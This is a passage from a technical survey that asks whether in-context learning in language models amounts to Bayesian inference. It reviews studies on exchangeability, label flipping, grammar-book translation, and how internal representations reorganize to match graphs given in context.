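In *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025) accept that models violate exchangeability but argue that this reduces accuracy only slightly. A transformer can respond to the order of the examples because it receives a positional encoding, a signal that marks each token's position in the text. An early version of the paper treats satisfying the martingale property as equivalent to ignoring order, but the discounted rule is a counterexample.

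The revised version claims less and is more convincing. It averages a model's predictions over many orders of the same examples and compares the result with a Bayesian reference. For coin tosses, the averaged predictions of Qwen2.5-7B were within 0.011 bits of the reference after 4 tosses and 0.002 bits after 256. After 4 tosses they were also 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the observed frequency of heads. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because in 52 percent of those cases one side of the coin hadn't come up yet, so the observed frequency gave that side a probability of zero.

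On 1,200 exam questions with eight examples each, changing the order of the examples typically moved the probability of the right answer by about 0.016. Averaging the predictions over 16 orders improved the log loss only from 0.7235 to 0.7212, which supports the claim that order has little effect on this benchmark. That the loss improved at all doesn't show whether the model follows Bayes' rule, because averaging predictions in this way can't worsen the average log loss of any predictor.

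"Bayesian in expectation" therefore describes an average over orderings that the researchers calculated, whereas a user receives the prediction for a single ordering. Chlon and colleagues fairly conclude that the failures rule out an exact match with the posterior, but that the model's predictions could still compete with Bayesian ones.

### Confidence in an answer or hypothesis

In *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answered questions and stated their confidence, with and without a passage of evidence. On science questions, the average confidence was:

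| Evidence | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.925 |
| Correct and relevant | 0.943 | 0.986 |
| Conflicting with the right answer | 0.827 | 0.875 |
| About a different question | 0.714 | 0.861 |

Good evidence raised confidence, as it should. Irrelevant evidence lowered confidence more than conflicting evidence did, though it should have left confidence unchanged. On mathematics problems, conflicting evidence raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 8 to 2 percent.

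These comparisons aren't a clean test of Bayes' rule, though. Each figure is the model's confidence in whichever answer it gave, and the evidence may have changed that answer. Bayes' rule relates the probabilities of one hypothesis before and after the evidence, so a fair test has to keep the hypothesis the same.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this with five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5. The models chose batches of simulated experiments in tasks such as improving a protein or a chemical reaction. After each batch, another language model read each model's reasoning and estimated how strongly it believed that each available option was part of the best design.

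One of their measures, which *Martingale Score* (2025) introduced, is the slope from a regression of each change in belief on the belief before it. By the martingale property, the slope should be zero. *Martingale Score* interprets a violation as entrenchment, in which beliefs move further toward a view already held. A negative slope instead means that strong beliefs tend to weaken.

The other measure compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. For a Bayesian, the two are equal on average. When the agent gives the 0.7 coin and the 0.3 coin equal probability, one toss moves her belief in the 0.7 coin from 0.5 to either 0.7 or 0.3, a squared change of 0.04. Her uncertainty, $p(1-p)$, falls from 0.25 to 0.21, which is also a change of 0.04.

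Akke and colleagues found that others had used both measures without correcting for measurement noise, which can look like overreaction. If an agent's belief stays at 0.5 but a noisy measurement puts it at 0.6, the next measurement will probably be lower, and the agent will seem to have overreacted. After correcting for this, they still found that the models overreacted at every step, whether the prompt gave the full chemical details, only generic labels with chemical descriptions, or no chemistry at all. Beliefs moved most after the first batch.

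Because these are beliefs about fixed hypotheses, the pattern can't be explained by the model treating the order of the data as meaningful. But overconfident priors could produce it. Suppose an agent gives the 0.7 coin a probability of 0.9 when both coins are in fact equally common. After one toss, Bayes' rule moves her belief to 0.955 or 0.794 with equal chance, so it falls to 0.874 on average. Both measures register an overreaction, even though she updated correctly. The martingale property holds when the data follow the agent's own predictive distribution, and experimental data may not follow the model's.

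### Why a model's predictions violate the property

Positional encoding allows a language model's predictions to depend on the order of the examples in its prompt. Chlon and colleagues altered the position signals in Qwen2.5-7B so that every example appeared to start at the same position. On a Bayesian prediction task, this cut the variance between orderings by a factor of 21 and raised the log loss slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. On a task in which the first example determined the answer, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

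But the encoding can't explain the size of the effect by itself. Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers on independent coin tosses. The transformers without an encoding ignored order completely, as their design guaranteed. In those with an encoding, the variance between orders was at most about 0.000001. In Qwen2.5-7B it was about 0.005, thousands of times larger, although the task and the size of the model also differed. The network in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* could also have responded to order, but it hardly did after training on data whose order was irrelevant.

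The difference probably comes from what the models learned, since order matters in most text. A model can also learn when order matters. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) fine-tuned models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments and then shuffled the earlier trials. Shuffling barely changed predictions in a task where people picked the odd one out of three items, because those trials are independent, but it did change them in a task where each offer depended on the person's previous answer.

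A Bayesian who believes that order matters can fail the martingale test even if her reasoning is correct. Suppose she gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss, but thinks that before each later toss there is a 10 percent chance that someone swaps the coin for a new one whose rate of heads averages 0.5. She then gives heads 0.65 on the toss after next, and 0.56 on the toss ten after the next. This drift would show up as a violation in $T_1$. The mixture of hidden Markov models that Xie and colleagues proposed isn't exchangeable either.

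This defense needs independent support, because someone could explain any drift by inventing a suitable belief about order. One way to test it would be to tell a model that the examples are in random order and check whether the drift disappears.

Instruction tuning may be a third cause. Log loss rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text, but tuning rewards it for giving good answers, so the argument that training favors Bayesian predictions no longer applies in the same way. Falck and colleagues found that GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5 in their coin experiments, and GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4, and they suggest tuning as a possible reason. The discount factors give mixed support, since they fell with tuning in Gemma and Llama but rose in Mistral.

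None of these causes gives the model a new hypothesis. A position signal can change how much an example counts, tuning can change how the model answers, and a belief about changing coins can be part of the prior from the start. The coin tests also leave little room for awareness to grow, because heads and tails are the only outcomes and the simplest prior over coins already covers every rate.

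## Giving a language model tasks that contradict or exceed its pretraining

Prompts with labelled examples allow harder tests than coin tosses do, because the labels can contradict what the model learned in pretraining or be symbols with no meaning outside the prompt.

### Recognizing a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguish two ways in which a model can benefit from examples. In task recognition, the model infers from the kinds of input and label that the task is, say, to judge whether movie reviews are positive, and then judges the new review as it would have anyway. In task learning, it picks up a mapping from inputs to labels that pretraining did not contain. Recognition makes no use of which label goes with which input, so a model limited to it satisfies

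$$p\big(y\mid x,(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)\big)=p\big(y\mid x,\{x_i\},\{y_i\}\big)$$

Researchers separate the two abilities by changing the labels:

- Random labels say nothing about the mapping, so only recognition can help.
- Flipped labels swap "positive" and "negative", so a model that follows the examples will call a good review negative.
- Arbitrary symbols, such as "foo" and "bar", are useless to a model that can't learn from the pairs which symbol stands for what.

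In the latent-concept account of Xie and colleagues, the pairs are evidence about the concept like everything else in the prompt, so the predictions depend on which concepts the prior contains. Suppose it contains three concepts for labelling reviews. The ordinary concept gives the right label with probability 0.9, the flipped concept with probability 0.1, and a careless concept with probability 0.5. The flipped concept has a prior of one in a million and the careless one a prior of one in 10,000. Bayes' rule then gives these posteriors:

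| Labels in the prompt | After 16 examples | After 32 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | ordinary, almost certain | ordinary, almost certain |
| Random, half of them right | ordinary 74%, careless 26% | careless, over 99.9% |
| Flipped | flipped 99% | flipped, over 99.99% |

After 16 random labels, this Bayesian still gives the right label a probability of 0.80, so its confidence has changed but its accuracy hasn't. If the flipped concept had zero prior probability, flipped labels would concentrate the posterior on the careless concept, and accuracy would fall to chance but never below it.

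When the labels are arbitrary symbols, "foo" is equally likely at first to mean positive or negative, and a single example shifts the odds to 9 to 1 in favor of the meaning it supports. Under the Bayesian account, the model should therefore learn the task quickly, provided that its prior includes familiar categories under arbitrary names.

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels of all the examples in a prompt with random ones. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters on up to 26 datasets, usually with 16 examples. They used each model in two ways, comparing either the probabilities of the labels given the input or the probabilities of the input given each label. Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points in classification tasks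 and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks.

Other changes to the examples hurt performance more. Replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings. When the model predicted labels from inputs, using random English words as the labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points compared with random labels from the right set. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mainly show which labels are possible, what the inputs look like and how the two are laid out.

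Others have cited this as evidence for Xie and colleagues' account, since the models seemed to select a task they had already learned. But one of the experiments is hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule. When every label in the prompt was wrong, two smaller models still kept 92 to 100 percent of the benefit of having examples in most settings, although one of them, GPT-J, lost nearly 10 points in classification. With two classes, labels that are always wrong are flipped labels, and in the example above, 16 of them multiply the odds of the flipped concept by about two quadrillion. A model whose output barely changes either gives that concept an extremely small prior or isn't using the pairs as evidence, which would not be Bayesian inference.

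### Flipped labels and model size

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that larger models do react to flipped labels. They gave 16 examples per class, flipped a growing share of the labels, and scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the flipped examples would score below 50 percent.

The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3 percent with no flipped labels to 22.5 percent with all labels flipped. Complete reversal would have given 9.7 percent, so the model reversed most of its answers. Accuracy fell as low as 31 percent for Google's PaLM models and changed little for small models. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about 50 percent, as one would expect of a Bayesian learner whose prior includes careless labeling but not flipped labeling. However, a network too weak to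 keep track of the input-label pairs might also fall to about 50 percent.

When the labels were "foo" and "bar", small models lost much of their accuracy and large ones lost very little. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM with 8 or 62 billion parameters did no better than guessing, but the 540-billion-parameter version did clearly better. All three were trained on the same data, so the training task distribution can't explain the difference. Either the largest model acquired a different implicit prior from the same text, or it is better at using the evidence.

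Wei and colleagues also compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version tuned to follow instructions. Tuning improved accuracy when the labels were "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points for the smallest model. But when every label in the prompt was flipped, the tuned models' accuracy did not fall below chance, as it would have if they had followed the flipped labels. This makes sense if tuning lowered the prior of the flipped mapping without weakening the models' use of evidence, much as Arora and colleagues found for harmful behavior.

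Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets, using correct labels, random labels or arbitrary symbols. They reassigned the symbols for every prompt because even "0" had negative connotations for the models. Accuracy with random labels hardly varied with model size or the number of examples. It was above chance even in models with 350 million parameters, by about 10 points for GPT-3 and 5 for OPT. Accuracy with symbols rose steeply in large models as examples were added, and with 16 examples the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate as with correct labels. The rise was slower on harder tasks.

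By these measures, task recognition appears early and task learning emerges with scale. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) also report, in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, that the two abilities compete during pretraining and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

None of this shows that large models gain new hypotheses. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might map the symbols back to concepts from pretraining, which would make task learning "an advanced form of 'task recognition'". A prior over familiar distinctions with interchangeable names would be enough to explain the results. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) likewise argues that adapting to flipped or unrelated labels is consistent with Bayesian updating. It is, but that is weak evidence for the Bayesian account because nobody has measured the prior.

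### Confidence that levels off

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probabilities that LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models gave to each answer, with every number of examples that fit in the prompt. Where a model did better than guessing when the examples had correct labels, random labels almost always made its predictions worse. On movie reviews, random labels reduced the probability that the largest LLaMA-2 gave to the right label by a factor of about 1.7 on average.

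Kossen and colleagues think Min and colleagues missed this because they measured accuracy instead of probabilities, stopped at 16 examples, mostly used small models, and included tasks on which the models were barely better than guessing. The three-concept example supports the first two reasons, since 16 random labels there reduce confidence but not accuracy, and 32 destroy both.

With flipped labels, the models predicted the flipped label better than chance, but their confidence levelled off below what they reached with ordinary labels. Telling the models about the flip helped at first and then made no difference. Kossen and colleagues conclude that examples cannot fully overcome preferences from pretraining, and they dispute Wei and colleagues' claim that large models override them. They disagree partly because they use "override" differently. Wei and colleagues mean that most answers follow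 the flipped labels, while Kossen and colleagues mean that the model becomes as sure of the new mapping as it was of the old one.

A lasting gap in confidence between flipped and normal labels is a problem for the simple Bayesian account. If the flipped mapping has any prior probability, consistent examples should eventually make it nearly certain, and a low prior only delays this. But the confidence of a Bayesian who thinks the labels may return to normal at any moment would also level off. In support of this, Kossen and colleagues found that when the labelling changed halfway through a prompt, the models favored the later version.

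They also asked models to tell which of two of the researchers had written a private message, a task that no model could have seen. All but one of the models they tried did better than guessing. The two writing styles were new to the models, but telling authors apart by style is an old task, and a prior over possible differences in style could contain the right one.

### Hundreds of examples

Kossen and colleagues could add examples only until they reached the prompt-length limits of the models they tested. Later models accept much longer prompts, and in 2024 Agarwal and colleagues reported that hundreds of examples could override associations from pretraining, including the usual meanings of sentiment labels. If so, at least some of the preferences that had looked permanent persisted only because the prompts contained too few examples.

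*MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that ordinary language models struggle to learn from many examples on standard machine-learning problems. After continued pretraining on artificial problems drawn from millions of random causal models, a model's accuracy on new problems rose steadily as the number of examples increased from 8 to 1,024. The extra training changed the weights, so the improvement came from a better prior or better use of evidence, either of which the model acquired before it received the prompt.

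### Belief as log-odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put numbers on the contest between prior and evidence. They consider two concepts, a target such as a psychopathic persona and its complement. Bayes' rule becomes a sum when one takes logarithms of the odds:

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}+\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

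If every example counts equally in favor of the target $c$, the last term grows in proportion to the number of examples, $N$. In practice, later examples add less, so Bigelow and colleagues let the term grow as $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$.

They combine this with activation steering, in which one adds a vector to a model's internal activations. To find the vector, they average the activations at one layer over inputs that show the target behavior, do the same for inputs that show the opposite, and subtract. They then add $m$ times this vector while the model reads a prompt. If the network represents the log-odds of a concept along a straight line, the addition shifts them by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. A shift that doesn't depend on the evidence acts like a change in the prior. The full model is

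$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=a\,m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ is the original log prior odds and $a$ measures the effect of steering. The probability of the target behavior is $1/(1+e^{-L})$, with $L$ the log-odds. For illustration, take $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $a=2$:

| Examples | Without steering | With steering, $m=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
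| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

As examples are added, the log-odds rise smoothly, but the probability follows an S-shaped curve from near zero to near one. A model can therefore seem unaffected by dozens of examples and then change its behavior within a few more. Steering moves the crossing point from 36 examples to 16.

Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with five personas that such models normally avoid. The prompts contained up to 128 yes-or-no questions answered as the persona would. The researchers fitted the four parameters at some steering strengths and predicted the model's behavior at others. The correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for the number of examples at the crossing point. Results were similar for Qwen, Gemma and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The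 correlation was 0.87 for personas the models adopt readily and 0.96 for financial sentiment with permuted labels, the task taken from Agarwal and colleagues. That task needed substantially more examples than the personas did.

The additive effect of steering and examples is the most interesting part of the result. It can't be a simple bias toward "yes", because the persona's answer was "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the rest. The high correlations are limited evidence for this particular formula, because the held-out points lie on the same smooth surface as the fitted ones. Another formula with an S-shape and a constant shift would probably fit nearly as well. The formula also describes averages over many prompts, and it fails under strong steering, which pushes the answers toward 50-50.

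Bayes' rule for independent examples requires the exponent $\alpha$ to be 0. With $\alpha=0.5$, a hundred examples carry only ten times the weight of one, which might explain some of the levelling off that Kossen and colleagues saw. But the formula assumes that there are two concepts with positive prior odds, so a good fit is no evidence about how the target came to be among the hypotheses.

### Translating from a grammar book

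Tasks with personas and sentiment labels require a model to rearrange what it already has, but translating a language it has never read would seem to require more. Kalamang has virtually no presence on the web, according to *Cartridges* (2025). In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues built Machine Translation from One Book, a benchmark in which a model translates between Kalamang and English using a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences in its prompt. The results suggested that a model could learn to translate a language by reading a linguist's description of it.

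Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, tested which parts of the book had helped. They separated its example sentences and word pairs from its explanations and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash. They scored the translations with chrF++, which measures character and word overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
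|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Example sentences and word pairs from the book | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the text and account for nearly all of the benefit. Prompting with the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than prompting with the examples alone for translation into Kalamang. But Aycock and colleagues found that each prompt's score depended closely on how many of the test sentences' words it contained, and the whole book contains more of those words. They found no evidence that the explanations improved translation. Results were similar for Nepali and Guarani, which the model had probably seen in training.

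Grammar may have helped when it was given as glosses, which break each word into parts and label their functions. Adding glosses to plain sentence pairs raised the score for translation into Kalamang from 26.6 to 33.7, but glosses also show the model more vocabulary, so the cause of the gain is uncertain. On tasks closer to linguistics, such as picking the original sentence over one with its words shuffled, a list of the language's general features combined with the book's examples worked best.

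Later work has mostly agreed. *Back to School* (2024) gave GPT-4-turbo whole grammar books for 16 languages. *Speaking of Language* (2026) calls the resulting translations into English "almost usable" for the least-documented of these languages, with scores of 25 to 55. It also notes doubts about whether models can use the grammar descriptions. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites findings that step-by-step reasoning made such translations worse and that models have trouble finding the relevant rule.

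*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tests translation between pairs of invented formal languages and puts their complete grammar in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to search a book. Accuracy still fell markedly as the grammar or the sentences grew. The most common errors were choosing the wrong word from the target vocabulary, inventing words, and leaving words untranslated.

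Gemini learned from its prompt, since its scores roughly tripled. But it mostly used pairs of words and sentences, and a learner that expects an unknown language to have words for familiar things can learn such pairs by ordinary conditioning. Its failure with explanations doesn't show that the hypothesis space is closed, either, because the rules of Kalamang might lie within that space and the model might still be bad at applying them.

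### Proving that a task is new

All these tests depend on the task being absent from pretraining, which nobody can establish. The training text runs to trillions of tokens, and developers often keep it secret. Even a complete search for a passage would not find every paraphrase of it.

Researchers can test a model on material that was not in its training data, such as the private messages that Kossen and colleagues used. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) used a 373-page grammar of Kanuri that nobody had digitized before. But the training data may still include other text in the language, and Kalamang becomes a weaker test as papers about the benchmark accumulate online. Researchers can also check how well a model translates a language without help in the prompt. Gemini scored 12.7 from Kalamang into English, compared with 65.2 from Nepali, which suggests that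 it knew very little Kalamang.

Researchers have no comparable way to check whether pretraining covered a task's components. Flipping a sentiment label combines judging sentiment with negation, and translating from a grammar book combines looking up words with reordering them. An invented formal language is new, but textbooks contain many rewriting rules like the ones that define it. A model could therefore succeed on a new combination because its prior already covered the parts and the ways of combining them. Researchers can be sure what the training data lacks only if they generate it themselves, as Raventós and colleagues did for regression, but networks trained this way have never learned a human language.

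## Measuring how representations reorganize in context

*ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines a model's internal representations while the model learns a random arrangement of familiar words from its prompt. Sixteen words fit on a 4 × 4 grid in about 2.6 trillion distinct ways, so the pretraining text is very unlikely to contain the arrangement an experimenter picks at random.

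Park and colleagues studied representations, the vectors of internal activations that a model computes for each token at each layer. The vector for "apple" depends on both the word and the text before it. They asked whether these vectors would come to reflect the arrangement in the prompt instead of the words' ordinary meanings.

A Bayesian whose prior already covered all 2.6 trillion arrangements would reach a different posterior for each, so a new pattern of activations would not show that the model had gained a new hypothesis. The pattern may still show how the model gets from prompt to prediction, including whether it works out the whole graph or only keeps track of which words have followed which.

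### Tracing a hidden graph

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose words with unrelated meanings, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", and assign them at random to the nodes of a graph. The main graphs were a grid of 16 words, a ring of 10 and a hexagonal lattice of 30.
2. Write out a sequence of words. On the grid, the sequence is a random walk that moves to a neighboring node at each step. For the ring, it is a list of randomly chosen neighboring pairs.
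3. Give the sequence to Llama-3.1-8B. At various points, take the last 50 tokens and average the activations of each word at a given layer.
4. Project the averages onto two dimensions and plot them.

The prompt never mentions a graph. The model's score at each step is the total probability it gives to valid next words. If "car" has the neighbors "apple" and "bird", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, it scores 0.7. A model that spread its probability evenly over the grid's 16 words would score about 0.19 on average, since a word has three neighbors on average.

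The projection in step 4 uses principal component analysis. Each word's average is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The first principal component is the direction in which the points are most spread out, and the second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first. Plotting the points along these two directions preserves as much of the spread as a flat picture can, but it leaves out variation in all other directions.

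The plot showed no sign of the graph when the context was short, but with enough context, the words at layer 26 of 32 lay roughly where they were on the hidden grid. The ring appeared in the same way. At layer 6, "apple" and "orange" were still close together, as their meanings would suggest, but by about layer 26 they were on opposite sides, where the experimenters had placed them. The plotted grid was stretched in the middle and cramped at the edges, which Park and colleagues attribute to the walk visiting the central words more often. They found similar results in four other Llama and Gemma models.

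### Dirichlet energy

A plot can suggest a grid to someone who expects one, so Park and colleagues also measured how closely the representations followed the graph. Dirichlet energy adds up the squared distances between the representations of neighboring nodes:

$$E(X)=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2$$

$A_{ij}$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ are neighbors and 0 otherwise, and $x_i$ is the average vector for word $i$. The sum counts each edge twice, once from each end.

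Take the path A–B–C, in which B is a neighbor of both A and C, and suppose each representation is a single number:

| Positions of A, B and C | Energy | Energy after standardizing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 10 | 15 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | undefined |

In the first row, both edges have length 1, so the energy is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. In the second, B is too far from A, and the energy is 2 × (4 + 1) = 10. The last two rows show that the measure needs a control, because shrinking the whole layout lowers the energy without improving the order, and putting every word at the same point lowers it to zero.

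Park and colleagues therefore standardized the representations, subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, and repeated the measurement. In the table, this gives the first and third layouts the same energy and removes the collapsed one. The results on the model's activations were similar to the originals but noisier, especially for rings. The plots also show that the words had not collapsed to one point.

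Low energy also explains why a graph becomes visible in the first two principal components. Suppose we give each node of the path a number, so that the numbers add up to zero and their squares add up to 1. The energy is lowest when the numbers are proportional to −1, 0 and 1, which puts the nodes in order. For a larger graph, we can use as coordinates the two such sets of numbers that have the lowest energy and are at right angles to each other. This often gives a good drawing of the graph, called a spectral embedding. Park and colleagues prove that when representations must keep a certain amount of spread, those with minimal energy have this drawing as their first two principal components.

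They also conjecture that the model implicitly searches for a low-energy layout. The theorem describes what low-energy representations look like, however they arose, so it doesn't establish that the model performs such a search.

### The order of events and the memorization baseline

As the context grew, the energy fell, reaching its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb quickly. Park and colleagues infer that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions, and that the reorganization enables it to do the task. The order of events fits that claim, but would also fit a single process that affects the representations early and the predictions later.

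To test for simple copying, they calculated how well a memorizing model would do. It succeeds whenever the current word has already occurred in the prompt. If the words are random draws from $n$ possibilities, the chance that a given word has occurred among $l$ tokens is

$$1-\Big(\frac{n-1}{n}\Big)^{l}$$

For 25 words and 50 tokens, the chance that a given word has already appeared is 87 percent. Requiring two earlier occurrences lowers it to 60 percent. Neither curve matched the model's accuracy, which rose slowly until a turning point and then much faster. The turning point came later on larger grids, following a power law.

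Park and colleagues compare the turning point to percolation. When edges are added at random between separate nodes, small clusters form first, and then most of them join into one large cluster over a narrow range of edge counts. The model might likewise need to see enough edges to connect most of the graph. They consider the analogy loose, because a proper test would need graphs at least a hundred times larger than theirs.

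The memorization baseline describes a perfect copier, which uses a word's successors fully after they have appeared once or twice, so it does not rule out slower copying. A real copying mechanism might need many repetitions to outweigh the model's usual predictions for the word after "apple". A long context provides those repetitions, because a 16-word grid has only 48 possible steps and a walk of 1,400 words takes each of them about 29 times.

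### When the words already have an order

The days of the week already form a ring in Llama's representations, in calendar order. Park and colleagues placed the seven days on a new ring in a shuffled order and repeated the experiment. At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the calendar ring, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

With enough context, the model's predictions followed the new ring anyway. The components that dominate a plot are therefore a poor guide to what determines the predictions. Components are ranked by how far apart they place the words, and a small difference between activations can affect later layers more than a large one.

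How to describe this result is partly a matter of taste. *Structured In-Context Task Representations*, an abstract on similar experiments, describes the examples as overriding the prior by building a representation in other dimensions. Park and colleagues describe the new structure as present but unable to dominate. Reading the sizes of the two rings as the probabilities of two hypotheses would be a mistake, because someone certain of the new order within the game would still know that Tuesday comes after Monday.

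Other kinds of prompt may also displace the old structure. *Context Is King* (2026) reports that the geometry follows the context when a prompt directly specifies relations that conflict with those from pretraining. Park and colleagues' prompts conveyed the new order only through examples of neighboring days.

### How copying solves the task

In March 2026, Arditi, in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, offered a simpler explanation that doesn't require the model to work out a graph. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Suppose the walk has contained "apple bird" and now returns to "apple":

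1. When the model first read "bird", a previous-token head added information to its vector about the word before it, "apple".
2. At the new "apple", an induction head searches the earlier positions for one whose preceding word was "apple", and finds "bird".
3. The head raises the score of "bird" as the next word.

Successive words in a random walk are always neighbors, so any word the circuit retrieves is a valid next step. Once "apple" has occurred many times, the circuit can spread probability over all the words that have followed it.

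Copying of this kind is compatible with Bayesian inference. A Bayesian could treat each word's successors as a separate problem and start with a uniform prior over their probabilities. If "apple" has occurred 20 times, followed 12 times by "bird" and 8 times by "house", she would give "bird" a probability of (12 + 1)/(20 + 16), or 0.36, and "house" 0.25. Her predictions depend only on counts of what came next, the same information an induction circuit uses. After 1,000 words on the grid, she would give valid neighbors a total probability of about 0.84 on average, compared with about 0.90 for Llama.

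A Bayesian whose prior contained only grids would need far fewer words, and she would make different predictions about steps she hadn't seen. After "apple bird", for example, she would know that "bird apple" was possible too. The dispute between copying and graph inference is therefore largely about which prior the model's predictions imply, and its predictions for steps missing from the prompt are the best evidence.

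Arditi tested the copying explanation on the 4 × 4 grid by switching off attention heads, that is, setting their outputs to zero. To find the relevant heads, Arditi gave Llama-3.1-8B random sequences of 32 tokens followed by an exact repeat, and ranked its 1,024 heads by how strongly they attended to the positions that each kind of head should look at. Switching them off had these effects on accuracy after a long walk:

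| Heads switched off | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Both kinds of head matter. But without the top 32 induction heads, the model still did about twice as well as chance, and its accuracy kept rising with more context. Weaker induction heads might explain the remaining accuracy, or the model might also use some other method.

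### How averaging neighbors produces a map

Ablating the induction heads left the grid visible in the plot, but ablating the previous-token heads removed it. Induction heads therefore help to explain the predictions, but the grid must come from something that depends on the previous-token heads.

Arditi's explanation is that these heads mix each word's vector with that of its predecessor, which in a random walk is always a neighbor. Averaging over many occurrences of "apple" then gives a vector for "apple" plus an average of its neighbors:

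$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}e_j$$

$e_i$ is the word's original vector and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbors.

The path A–B–C shows why this produces a map. Suppose the three words start as unrelated vectors of equal length, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so that every pair is equally far apart. After mixing, A becomes (1, 1, 0), B becomes (0.5, 1, 0.5) and C becomes (0, 1, 1). B is now exactly halfway between A and C, so the points lie on a straight line in the same order as the path. Mixing lowers the Dirichlet energy from 8 to 2 without searching for a layout or representing the path as a whole.

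Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each. One round of mixing turned the plot from a shapeless cloud into a recognizable grid. Individual activations in Llama also showed traces of mixing. The activation for "math" tended to lie between the average for "math" and the average for the word before it, whether that was "plane" or "egg".

This weakens the evidence for an implicit search, because both explanations predict falling energy and a map in the first two components. Arditi concludes that the map is a by-product of how the model solves the task.

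The timing remains a problem for this explanation. Previous-token heads are active from the first words of the prompt, so the map should appear early, yet it becomes clear only after many tokens. Park and colleagues always averaged over the last 50 tokens, however long the prompt, so more averaging can't explain the delay. Arditi acknowledges the problem and suggests that a theory of repeated mixing, across layers as well as across the context, may explain it. The toy model also leaves out the transformation that a real head applies to a vector before adding it, and Arditi tested only the square grid.

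### Moving and removing the map

Park and colleagues had already run a small causal test. They changed the coordinates of the last word's activation in a prompt on the first few principal components to those of a different word. They then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbor of that word.

| Intervention | Ring | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% |
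| First two components | 61% | 57% |
| First three components | 77% | 68% |

The components clearly affect the predictions, though Park and colleagues consider them only part of the explanation. Copying could produce the same result. The components help distinguish the words, so the change may cause an induction head to match "apple" with "sun" and copy what has followed "sun".

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, replicated the main result and found maps for several new graph shapes. When the words and their places on the graph were fixed, ten different walks produced maps in nearly the same directions of the activation space. To remove the map, Ransome combined these into three directions and deleted the activations' components along them. Accuracy fell from 89.4 to 69.5 percent, whereas deleting three random directions left it at 89.7 percent.

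Ransome also removed the map's directions while heads were switched off. Removing the top 32 previous-token heads reduced accuracy to 28 percent, and removing the map's directions as well reduced it to 20 percent, barely above chance. The effects also added up when only the top two heads were off. Ransome concludes that the map is a significant part, but not all, of how these heads contribute to the task.

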